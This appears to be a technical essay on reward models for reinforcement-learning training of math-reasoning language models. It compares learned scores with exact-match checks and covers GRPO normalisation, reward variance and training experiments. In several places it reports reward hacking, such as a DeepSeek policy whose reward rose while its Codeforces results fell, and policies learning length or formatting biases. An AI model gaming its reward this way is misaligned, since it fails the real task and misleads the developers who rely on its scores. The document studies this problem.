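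The difference is useful in this example because a one-line calculation that ignores half the problem is usually wrong. The reward model has learned to give such calculations low scores, so a policy trained on those scores would learn to avoid them. But the reward model learns any feature that correlates with correctness in the training data in the same way. AceMath's responses came from models as weak as Llama 2 7B and as strong as Qwen2.5 72B, so a correct solution could score low just because it was written in the style of the weaker models. The developers noticed one such problem with short solutions and added training examples from 2,000 multiple-choice questions to counter it.

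Their ranking step could add more such differences. It favours correct responses that the older reward model scored highly and incorrect ones that it scored low, so the new model can learn the older model's preferences as well as which responses are correct.

When such a model gives different scores to two answers with the same exact-match verdict, the difference therefore largely reflects remaining uncertainty about whether each answer is correct. Once an exact-match check has accepted an answer, some of that uncertainty no longer applies. A low score on an accepted answer may mean that faulty reasoning happened to reach the right answer, or only that the solution was of an unusual kind.

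### Getting more than the verdict from the data

The most direct remedy is to include pairs in which both attempts receive the same verdict. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their Thinking Reward Model only on such pairs. They sampled reasoning from several open models on math and science problems and kept only attempts with verified correct answers. They then used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to compare pairs of attempts on how well they were organised, for instance whether they kept reopening settled questions, and on whether their steps were valid and concise. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged each pair several times in both orders, and they discarded ties and inconsistent results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the remaining 103,000 pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

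Exact match returns 1 for every response in this dataset, so it cannot explain any of the labels. The trained model agreed with 88.6 percent of held-out labels, but these are DeepSeek's judgements and not necessarily right. In a better test, Zhang and colleagues used the model to choose among 16 attempts by Qwen3-8B at each problem of the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition. Accuracy rose from 44.7 to 64.0 percent, even though the reward model had never trained on an incorrect attempt. Failed attempts are probably less focused and more repetitive, so choosing tidy reasoning also selects correct answers. The test has only 30 problems, but Zhang and colleagues repeated it five times.

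Such pairs are harder to label. Sun and colleagues assume that judges make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. In one of their examples, where quality is normally distributed, a judge gets 67.5 percent of labels right, and 84.3 percent when the variance in quality is ten times as large. Two correct solutions are often close in quality. DeepSeek returned ties for 232 of 1,497 pairs when Zhang and colleagues gave it the raw text without first mapping out the structure of the reasoning.

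Label errors can also create reward differences among correct responses if the error rate depends on the response. If a checker accepts 95 percent of correct answers in radians but only 60 percent of those in degrees, the log-odds formula scores the radian answers 2.54 points higher. The reward model has then learned a weakness of the checker, and a policy trained on that reward would learn it too. Other errors of this kind would help, such as annotators tending to mark "12 ÷ 4 = 3" as incorrect because of its reasoning. Their mistakes about the final answer would teach the reward model about flawed reasoning, which exact match misses.

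Correctness-built pairs are most clearly useful when there is no reference answer. *AceMath* tests this with best-of-N selection, in which a scorer picks one of N responses and gets credit if the answer is right. Here N was 8, the responses came from a mix of eight language models, and the results are averages over seven benchmarks:

| How the final answer is picked | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | 62.3 |
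| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion parameters | 62.8 |
| Majority vote among the eight answers | 65.0 |
| AceMath-RM, 7 billion parameters | 67.4 |
| AceMath-RM, 72 billion parameters | 69.5 |
| A perfect selector | 77.2 |

The Skywork models did worse than majority voting, which requires no reward model. AceMath's models also started from language models specialised in math, so the choice of pairs does not explain the whole difference. Still, a learned score for problems without reference answers is worth comparing with majority voting before it is adopted.

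### Changing the loss instead of the pairs

Developers have tried many replacements for the Bradley-Terry loss, with little benefit. Liu and colleagues trained their 27-billion-parameter model with seven alternatives. Some put more weight on difficult pairs, and others require a minimum gap between the two scores in a pair. Bradley-Terry had the best RewardBench average, at 93.8, and six of the alternatives scored between 92.3 and 93.7.

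The seventh, cross-entropy, scored only 87.6. It treats each response separately, as an example of "chosen" or "rejected":

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen)) − log(1 − σ(r(x, rejected)))

Most of the drop was in ordinary chat, where accuracy fell from 95.8 to 74.9. This is probably because "chosen" in a chat dataset means only "better than the other response", while cross-entropy pushes every chosen response towards a high score and every rejected one towards a low score. Cross-entropy should do less harm when responses are labelled by correctness, because "correct" means the same thing on every problem. It lowered the average score of AceMath's 72-billion-parameter model by only 0.9 points, to 68.7.

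Sun and colleagues defend this kind of classifier, arguing that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly and that also predicting the probability of each preference, as Bradley-Terry does, is a harder task. That argument suits best-of-N selection, where only the top response counts. But GRPO also uses the relative sizes of the reward gaps within a group, so two reward models with identical rankings can train a policy differently.

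When training data is built from correctness labels, the choice of loss makes little difference to what a reward model can learn. A classifier trained on correct and incorrect labels fits the log-odds of correctness directly, and a Bradley-Terry model fits the same log-odds up to a constant for each prompt. In both cases, the data contains no direct evidence about which of two correct responses is better.

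### What reward models respond to

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested what reward models base their estimates of correctness on. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, they altered the inputs of four scorers and measured how the scores and rankings changed. One scorer was an outcome reward model. The other three were process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and for these they used the score at the final step. All four estimate correctness, so the results apply more closely to a model like AceMath-RM than to one trained on general preferences.

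In one set of tests, they deleted the question and left only the solution. In another, they kept the question but replaced its numbers with random ones. Deleting the question changed the scores relatively little. Changing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on grade-school problems. They published these score changes only as density plots, but they gave accuracies for best-of-N selection with the question missing or swapped for another one:

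| Scorer | One response, no selection | Normal input | Question deleted | Another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5 billion parameters, N = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama outcome model, 8 billion parameters, N = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model, 8 billion parameters, N = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Deleting the question lowered accuracy from 67.4 to 67.2 percent with a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and 16 responses. Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend mainly on whether a solution is coherent, and little on whether it answers the question.

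That conclusion is a little too strong. Solutions usually repeat the important numbers, so a scorer can reconstruct much of a deleted question. The wrong-question test also shows that the scorers use the question when they have one, because a mismatched question eliminated the Llama models' entire gain. Deleting the question reduced the gain for those models too. The outcome model normally added 10.4 points to the accuracy of a single response, but it added 7.4 without the question.

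The response to the apples problem that leaves Jane out is coherent but wrong. Every step is valid arithmetic, and the division by 2 is an error only because the question says that Jane shares with 2 siblings. A scorer that relies mainly on the solution is therefore unlikely to mark it down.

Two papers from 2026 examine generative reward models, which write out their reasons before picking a response. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke experts' explanations of their preferences into separate points and measured the share of those points that a model also raised, which they call rationale consistency. Each point the model makes can match only one of the experts' points, so a vague remark cannot count several times.

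In one example, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the response the experts preferred. In its rationale, o3 identified that the other response exceeded the limit and never named the game, and it matched three of the experts' four points. The rationale from o3-mini listed the preferred response's emojis and a heading containing "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, and matched none of the four. Across the test, the two models chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower.

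Even the best of the 19 models had a rationale consistency of only about 40 percent, though some of the unmatched reasons may be good ones that the experts did not list. More worryingly, rationale consistency declined when Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for picking the right response. Multiplying that reward by a score for matching the experts' reasons reversed the decline, and consistency reached 37 percent, compared with 25 percent under the ordinary reward. The resulting model also picked the right response more often, by 3 points on one benchmark and 7 on another.

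*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a model's correct choice between two responses came with a flawed critique. The rate was 26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model from *RM-R1*. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the critiques by comparing them with human ones, so its own rate deserves some caution. On MATH-500, a set of math problems with known answers, right answers seldom came with invalid reasoning. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, since a guess between two responses is right half the time but a guess at the answer to a math problem is almost never right.

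The same explanation applies to training on pairs, including those that match a correct solution with an incorrect one. The reward model only has to choose between two responses, and a stray token or a familiar style can be enough to choose correctly. If the model returns only a number, without written reasons, nobody can check for this by reading its output.

### Why ranking may need less than verification

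A reward model can be useful without being able to verify a solution. Xu, Dong and colleagues suggest that current reward models may be better at ranking responses than at verifying their logic. In GRPO, all responses in a group answer the same question, so a score that depends only partly on the question can still rank them correctly if the bad ones contain visible mistakes.

The reply works best for mistakes that a policy already makes. If training rewards coherence, the policy may produce more solutions like the one that leaves Jane out, which are coherent but answer a different question. An exact-match check would catch those whenever their final answer is wrong, and the reward model would then have to rank only the responses that the check leaves tied. But the best-of-N results measure how well a scorer picks a correct answer from a mix of correct and incorrect ones, and a scorer could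 do this perfectly while ordering the correct responses at random.

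## Testing whether a learned score says more than right or wrong

A developer can test before training whether a reward model orders the correct responses at random. The test needs a few hundred training prompts, a group of rollouts for each, and every rollout's exact-match verdict and learned score. The rollouts should come from the policy about to be trained, since a reward model can rank that policy's responses badly even if it ranks other models' responses well. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that such reward models were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

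### Three measurements on the policy's own rollouts

The table below shows eight invented rollouts for the apples problem, whose answer is 3. The last column gives the opinion of a person who read the steps.

| Rollout | Verdict | Score | Tokens | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 120 | Sound |
| B | 1 | 5 | 100 | Sound |
| C | 1 | 5 | 100 | Two errors that cancel |
| D | 1 | 3 | 60 | Sound |
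| E | 1 | 1 | 20 | "12 ÷ 4 = 3" |
| F | 0 | 2 | 40 | Sound, but gives the answer as "three", which this check cannot match |
| G | 0 | 0 | 60 | Leaves Jane out |
| H | 0 | −2 | 80 | Arithmetic error |

The first test is how often the learned score ranks an accepted rollout above a rejected one. Five accepted and three rejected rollouts make 15 pairs, and the accepted rollout scores higher in 14 of them, or 93 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both rollouts in a pair must answer the same prompt because Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable across prompts.

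A high figure here is necessary but is no evidence of extra information, since a perfect copy of the verdict would get 100 percent. To look for more, split the variance of the scores. Suppose a prompt has n rollouts and the check accepts k of them. Let m₁ be the mean score of the accepted rollouts and m₀ that of the rejected ones. Then

total squared deviation = k(n − k)/n · (m₁ − m₀)² + squared deviations from each verdict's own mean

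The first term is the variation that the verdict explains. In the example, m₁ is 4 and m₀ is 0, so this term is 15/8 × 16 = 30. The accepted scores contribute 16 to the second term and the rejected ones 8, for a total of 24. The verdict explains 30/54, or 56 percent, of the variation, and the other 44 percent is among rollouts with the same verdict. For a whole dataset, the explained share is the sum of the first terms over all prompts divided by the sum of both terms. Prompts whose rollouts all have the same verdict need a separate tally, because their first term is zero and only the learned score would influence the policy.

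The last step is to measure what the within-verdict part predicts. Among the accepted rollouts, length accounts for the entire score gap between sound and unsound reasoning. The three sound rollouts average 4.67 and the two unsound ones average 3, but the sound ones are also 33 tokens longer on average, and these five scores rise by exactly one point for every 20 tokens. B and C have the same length and the same score, although only B's reasoning is valid. Real scores are noisier, so a developer would compare many pairs of similar length, or fit a regression that includes length, formatting and soundness.

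The rejected rollouts provide more favorable evidence for the reward model. F is the shortest of the three but scores highest, and its answer is correct. The check wrongly rejected it, which made the reward model seem to get one pair wrong. Changing F's verdict to 1 raises the separation from 93 to 100 percent and lowers the within-verdict share from 44 to 40 percent. The reward model's score is useful here, though a better check could supply the same information.

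Labelling the reasoning is the hard part. Language models can do it, but Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found that many of them catch most flawed solutions but also reject good ones for trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, use a label that requires no judge. They cut a rollout off after 90 percent of its reasoning, have the policy finish it several times, and record how often the new endings pass the exact-match check. If the reasoning leads to the answer, most endings should pass.

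They also found that, among correct rollouts, new endings succeeded less often when the original was short, so a score that rises with length may partly reflect real reliability. Rewarding length is still risky, because a policy can write more without reasoning better. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) measured how far the number of reasoning steps differed from the reference solution on 45 questions. The average difference was 6.49 for a small model trained only on step rewards, against 3.64 for one trained only on final-answer rewards.

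### How often all eight rollouts share a verdict

Within-verdict differences could matter most when exact match gives every rollout the same reward. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, and the rollouts are independent, the chance that all eight share a verdict is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

The first term covers eight right answers and the second eight wrong ones.

| Chance of solving the problem | Groups of 8 with one verdict | Groups of 16 with one verdict |
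|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

Real datasets contain many problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B. On average, in 44 percent of groups of eight, all the attempts would get the same verdict. Drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43 percent, so assuming independence introduces little error. This share tends to grow during training as the policy learns to solve more of the problems.

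A learned score is one way to get a gradient from these groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples other prompts until it has enough groups with both right and wrong answers. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, DAPO improved performance on the hardest quarter faster than GRPO did, but it took 3.5 times as many samples. A developer considering a learned score for this purpose should compare it with using the same computing power for more rollouts.

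More sampling does not always produce a mix of right and wrong answers. In 64 attempts per problem, Llama-3.1-8B never solved 4.0 percent of the Big-Math problems and always solved another 7.2 percent. To help on the unsolved problems, a reward model would have to recognise progress in wrong solutions. On the problems that were always solved, accuracy can hardly improve, so a learned score would have to improve something else, such as the soundness of the reasoning or how well it carries over to harder problems.

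### How GRPO magnifies small differences

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a tiny gap in score can count as much as a wrong answer. If seven correct rollouts score 13.70 and an eighth scores 13.69, perhaps because of its formatting, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. Under exact match, a rollout would get the same advantage if it were the only wrong one among eight.

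*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the problem by writing a learned score as

r = f + ε

where f is the response's true quality and ε is noise with variance τ². The division gives the advantages in every group a variance of 1, and the noise makes up about τ² / (Var(f) + τ²) of it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. In a group with four right and four wrong answers whose true scores differ by 9, Var(f) is 20.25, and noise makes up 0.05 percent of the variance. In a group of eight correct answers whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, it makes up 80 percent. GRPO gives both groups equally large advantages.

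*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, all else equal, halving the variance of a prompt's rewards doubles the lower bound on the mean squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate for that prompt.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards helped when the reward was a Bradley-Terry score on prompts without checkable answers. A Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval rose from 48.7 to 52.6 percent. Removing the division made little difference with 0/1 rewards on math. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found much the same on GSM8K with a model of about a billion parameters. Dropping both the division and GRPO's length normalisation raised accuracy by 0.3 points with one random seed and 1.8 with another, gains about as large as the difference between seeds. GRPO's default therefore does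 little harm with exact match, but it can hurt results when a developer switches to a learned score and changes nothing else.

Dividing by each group's standard deviation can turn a small gap in reward into a large advantage. In an example from outside mathematics, *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains models to recommend lists of items, with a reward based on how many people named each item. If only one list in a group contains a particular item, the list gets the same advantage whether one of 40 people named that item or all 40 did. One run became unstable after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. That was the worst case. On a different model, with a control on list length, training was stable, and dividing by each group's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the whole batch's, even though the batch-wide version keeps small gaps small.

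In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view and deliberately enlarge small differences. They argue that a reward model trained on pairs is better at ordering responses than at measuring the distance between them. Their method ranks the group, discards the scores, and gives the top response an advantage of 2, the bottom one −2, and the rest evenly spaced values between them. On summarisation and chat, policies trained this way did better than those trained with GRPO at most checkpoints, according to language-model judges. The argument depends on the order being reliable, which the third measurement has to establish for eight correct math solutions. If the order mostly reflects length, ranking will reward length with the full range of advantages, even when the scores barely differ.

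### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

The drawback of dropping the division is that a group whose rewards barely differ then barely changes the policy. Razin and colleagues studied this effect, defining reward variance as the variance of the reward over responses sampled from the policy for a prompt. When this variance is low, the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same reward, so shifting probability among them hardly changes the average reward, and the gradient is close to zero.

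Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient cannot recover quickly either. The time a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

An eightfold drop in variance doubles this minimum. The bound covers both the true reward and the learned one, and its proof does not depend on where the rewards come from. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the exact-match reward has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 1.

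A reward model's accuracy is usually measured as the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, so it depends only on the order of the rewards. A model could give a policy's three likely responses rewards of 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, in perfect order, and the policy would barely improve for a very long time. Another could rank nearly every pair wrongly but give one good response a much higher reward than the rest, and the policy would soon learn to write that response. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate model can take arbitrarily long to produce an improvement that an inaccurate one produces quickly. They also prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy, since a model may give widely spread rewards to one policy's responses and nearly equal rewards to another's.

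The proofs assume very small learning steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few rollouts. The results that compare reward models also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every possible response. Unlike a language model, such a policy cannot apply what it learns from one solution to a similar one.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on general prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, an older reward model used to create many of Skywork's pairs, as the true reward. They trained five reward models, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy itself from 0 to 100 percent. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores while keeping the responses in the same order. They put all the rewards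 on a common scale.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, policy's own pairs for 100% of prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True order, shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The reward with shrunken gaps improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, gains from a learned reward levelled off sooner, and reward hacking could reverse them.

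Across the six reward models, excluding the true reward, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the purpose-built sixth model, and Razin and colleagues warn that the relationship can change with the choice of reward models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Their second experiment shows why both matter. Among four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

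Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would raise their variance, but it would also amplify the noise in the estimated gradient, and in preliminary experiments it did not change the pattern of results. GRPO's division is a similar rescaling, but with a different factor for each prompt. It makes the advantages larger without making the score better at distinguishing good solutions.

### Whether correct answers hide differences worth rewarding

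All of this assumes that correct solutions differ in ways that matter. Estimates of how often correct answers come from flawed reasoning vary widely. Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-32B read correct rollouts from three models on DAPO-Math, a set of competition problems, and it found flawed reasoning in 20 to 40 percent of the rollouts. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with exact match, accuracy rose, but the share of correct rollouts with flawed reasoning stayed near 30 percent. By contrast, Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each MATH-500 solution with a reference solution and found such cases extremely rare. The two studies used different problems and judges, and the measured rate will be higher if the judge counts minor faults or the policy can barely solve the problems.

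Problem difficulty probably explains part of the gap. In the test by Qian and colleagues, which uses the exact-match check instead of a judge, new endings for short, correct rollouts on the hardest problems succeeded only 74 percent of the time, and the success rate was higher for longer rollouts. Many incorrect rollouts were also on the right track, since new endings for them often reached the correct answer.

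Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that small models initially solved less than 10 percent of the time. Between 17 and 30 percent of these problems stayed below that level after training, even though the models had produced correct rollouts and received rewards for them. GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning in correct rollouts much lower on these unlearned problems than on the ones the models learned, and the gap widened during training.

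In one example, the model had to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. It described the region as a square with some negative coordinates, gave its area as 256, and multiplied by 1/8 without justification to get 32, which is the correct answer. A good learned score would give this solution less than the full reward it gets from exact match.

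It is less clear that such a score would help the model learn to solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried replaying correct rollouts and fine-tuning on correct solutions from another model, and neither closed the gap. They attribute this to the model's internal representations of these problems. If the policy seldom writes a sound solution, a reward for sound reasoning has few examples to reinforce.

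In some training experiments, rewarding better reasoning raised accuracy. Qian and colleagues replaced each rollout's reward with the success rate of eight new endings. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary GRPO in eight of ten comparisons on math and coding, tied in one, and slightly lower in one. The largest gains were 4.6 points on AIME 2025 and 3.9 on AIME 2026, both with Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. The sizes of these gains are somewhat uncertain because the AIME tests are small and Qian and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by its test accuracy. The method also raises the reward of promising incorrect rollouts and swaps some of them for correct continuations, so better ranking among correct answers explains at most part of the gain.

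Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, added a reward for partial reasoning that a second, smaller model could complete correctly. Average single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 76.2 to 77.0 percent, but the accuracy of a majority vote among 16 responses rose from 80.2 to 83.8 percent. A developer who measures only average accuracy might miss this gain in reliability.

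On other tasks, the reasoning seems to have little to do with the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer-based rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured whether cutting the reasoning short changed the model's answer, and whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. During training, the first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Where both ended up very low, training the model to answer without any reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training it with reasoning.

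Yu and colleagues then added rewards for the two measures. The reasoning improved, but accuracy was the same as with training on answers alone. A reward for reasoning can therefore be useful when people need to read and check the steps, even if the model solves no more problems. A developer who wants only correct answers would need evidence that the differences in score also predict success on new problems.

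## Training on the reward model instead of the exact-match check

Yin and colleagues trained one policy on a learned score and another on the exact-match check, then compared their test results. This is the most direct way to test whether the score predicts success on new problems. Both runs used the same 5,000 problems from the MATH training set, in the same order and with the same PPO settings, so only the reward differed. The learned score came from an 8-billion-parameter, second-generation Skywork reward model.

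### Same problems, different reward

Yin and colleagues ran the comparison on three starting models. In each of 60 iterations, the policy wrote one response of at most 3,072 tokens to each of 1,024 problems, and PPO then updated the policy four times. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500, OlympiadBench (competition problems), Minerva (university-level problems) and AIME (averaged over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams). The last column is the unweighted average of the other four.

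| Starting model | Reward | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Before training | 71.6 | 38.7 | 35.7 | 7.7 | 38.4 |
| | Exact match | 79.8 | 41.3 | 47.8 | 14.3 | 45.8 |
| | Reward model | 78.8 | 38.8 | 47.8 | 12.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Before training | 68.4 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 8.5 | 37.9 |
| | Exact match | 82.4 | 46.5 | 49.6 | 13.5 | 48.0 |
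| | Reward model | 79.8 | 43.6 | 51.8 | 14.9 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Before training | 43.6 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 2.8 | 20.5 |
| | Exact match | 46.8 | 14.1 | 25.4 | 3.5 | 22.5 |
| | Reward model | 47.8 | 16.4 | 28.3 | 3.7 | 24.1 |

On average, training on the reward model produced 82 percent of the exact-match check's gain for the smaller Qwen model and 95 percent for the larger one. Llama gained more from the reward model than from the check. Most of these differences are about as large as the gap between two runs of the same recipe. Yin and colleagues repeated only one configuration, a mix of math and chat prompts, which scored 80.6 and 78.6 on MATH-500 and 14.4 and 12.9 on AIME. On OlympiadBench, the check's lead for the two Qwen models is slightly larger than the 2.1 points between those runs, but the reward model leads by 2.3 points for Llama.

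In this setting, policies trained on the reward model learned mathematics about as well as those trained on the exact-match check. Unlike the check, the reward model can give different scores to two answers that are both right or both wrong. If the policies had learned much mathematics from those differences, training on the reward model should have produced higher accuracy. The differences may have helped a little, with the gain cancelled because the reward model scored some wrong answers above right ones. Final accuracies cannot separate the two effects.

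Using PPO may also have favoured the reward model, because PPO, unlike GRPO, does not magnify small score gaps within a group. The near-tie may therefore not hold under GRPO.

### Prompts that leave more to judge

Yin and colleagues also varied the prompts. One set had 5,000 questions from the web, mostly on science and engineering, with reference answers for a model-based verifier to use. Another had 5,000 chat prompts without reference answers, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. HumanEval and MBPP are coding tests. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a language-model judge prefers the policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model.

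| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Exact match | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Model-based verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
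| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The math scores barely differ between training setups. The policy trained on chat prompts scored within a point of the exact-match policy on MATH-500, and with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model it had the highest AIME score, 15.7.

Conversation scores depend on both the reward and the prompts. When training on math problems, switching to the reward model raised both conversation scores for all three starting models, by 1.6 to 6.6 points. With web questions, the switch added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval, and the policy trained on chat prompts scored higher still. The reward model therefore seems to add information mostly about how a good answer reads, which makes little difference when the training prompts are competition problems.

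Bias in the judge inflates the size of this effect but probably doesn't change its direction. The chat policy leads the exact-match policy on AlpacaEval by 31.3 points with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge and by 13.0 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat policy also writes longer answers, but it still leads on Arena-Hard, 77.0 to 62.8, after the scores are adjusted for length and formatting.

The coding gains need more caution. The exact-match policy's HumanEval score dropped from 58.5 to 7.3 after one pass through the math problems, but reached 81.1 by the fifth. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format. A rise on HumanEval may therefore reflect better formatting as much as better programming.

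Training can also use each reward on the prompts that suit it. Training first on math with the check and then on chat with the reward model gave the 4-billion-parameter model its best MATH-500 score, 83.2, and a score of 80.3 on Arena-Hard. That model had two full stages of training, though, so some of the gain may come from the extra 60 iterations. In a single stage with half math and half chat prompts, using the check for the math half gave 81.0 on MATH-500, against 78.6 when the reward model scored everything. However, the 78.6 comes from one of two repeated runs, and the other reached 80.6, only 0.4 points below the result with the check.

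### Does the reward model recognise correct answers?

Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference model may already encode some of what makes an answer correct. They did not test this, but it is plausible for their reward model, which was trained partly on fact-checked labels and did well on PPE Correctness. If the model ranks right answers above wrong ones most of the time, training on it resembles training on a noisy version of the exact-match check.

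The chat run suggests that this is not the main reason for the gains. Only about 220 of the 5,000 chat prompts (4.4 percent) concerned mathematics or statistics, so the reward model had few chances to score a correct calculation above an incorrect one. Yet MATH-500 accuracy rose as much as it did with 5,000 math problems. After one pass (four iterations), the policies trained on math with the check, math with the reward model and chat with the reward model had already made between half and three quarters of their final MATH-500 gains.

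A rival explanation is that the base model could already solve these problems and needed only a small change to solve them reliably. Experiments in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) support this. A base model wrote solutions, but wherever its top choice of token differed from that of a model trained with checkable rewards, the trained model's choice was used instead. These substitutions affected about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain in single-attempt accuracy from training. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent. If a small share of token choices accounts for most of the improvement, any reward that favours an orderly, complete response might teach many of them.

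Results from repeated sampling support the same conclusion. With one attempt at each AIME problem, the exact-match policy solves almost twice as many as Qwen3-4B-Base. With 32 attempts, the base model solves 33.3 percent, the exact-match policy and the policy trained on math with the reward model each solve 38.9 percent, and the chat policy solves 36.7 percent.

Part of the gain may come from the model learning to end its responses. Before training, a quarter of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses on Arena-Hard hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with at most 3.2 percent after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training general reasoning models, reports that reward-model training on prompts with no math or code still improved math and code scores, and that it tended to reduce repetition and verbosity. Yin and colleagues argue that their own gains reflect better reasoning,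 because the share of MATH-500 responses with reasoning errors fell from 26.6 percent to about 20 percent while formatting errors were rare throughout. But they count degenerate responses, such as ones that repeat a short string over and over, as reasoning errors, so having fewer of these responses would lower that share even if the model's reasoning had not improved.

A further experiment could separate the two explanations by sampling several rollouts per problem and subtracting from each learned score the average score of that problem's rollouts with the same exact-match verdict. The adjusted reward then averages zero for both right and wrong answers. If a policy trained on it improves as much as one trained on the original scores, the reward model's ability to distinguish right from wrong answers does not explain the improvement.

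### Why DeepSeek kept learned rewards away from reasoning

The best-known decision against learned rewards is in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). For math, code and logic, DeepSeek-AI used only rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and another of equal weight for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. Its stated reasons are that reward models risk reward hacking and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline.

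DeepSeek's published evidence of reward hacking is more limited than this reasoning suggests. DeepSeek used a preference reward model late in training, for general requests. The reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses to non-reasoning questions, judged by another DeepSeek model, and it scored only the final summary that the user reads. When DeepSeek trained the policy against this reward model for too long, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

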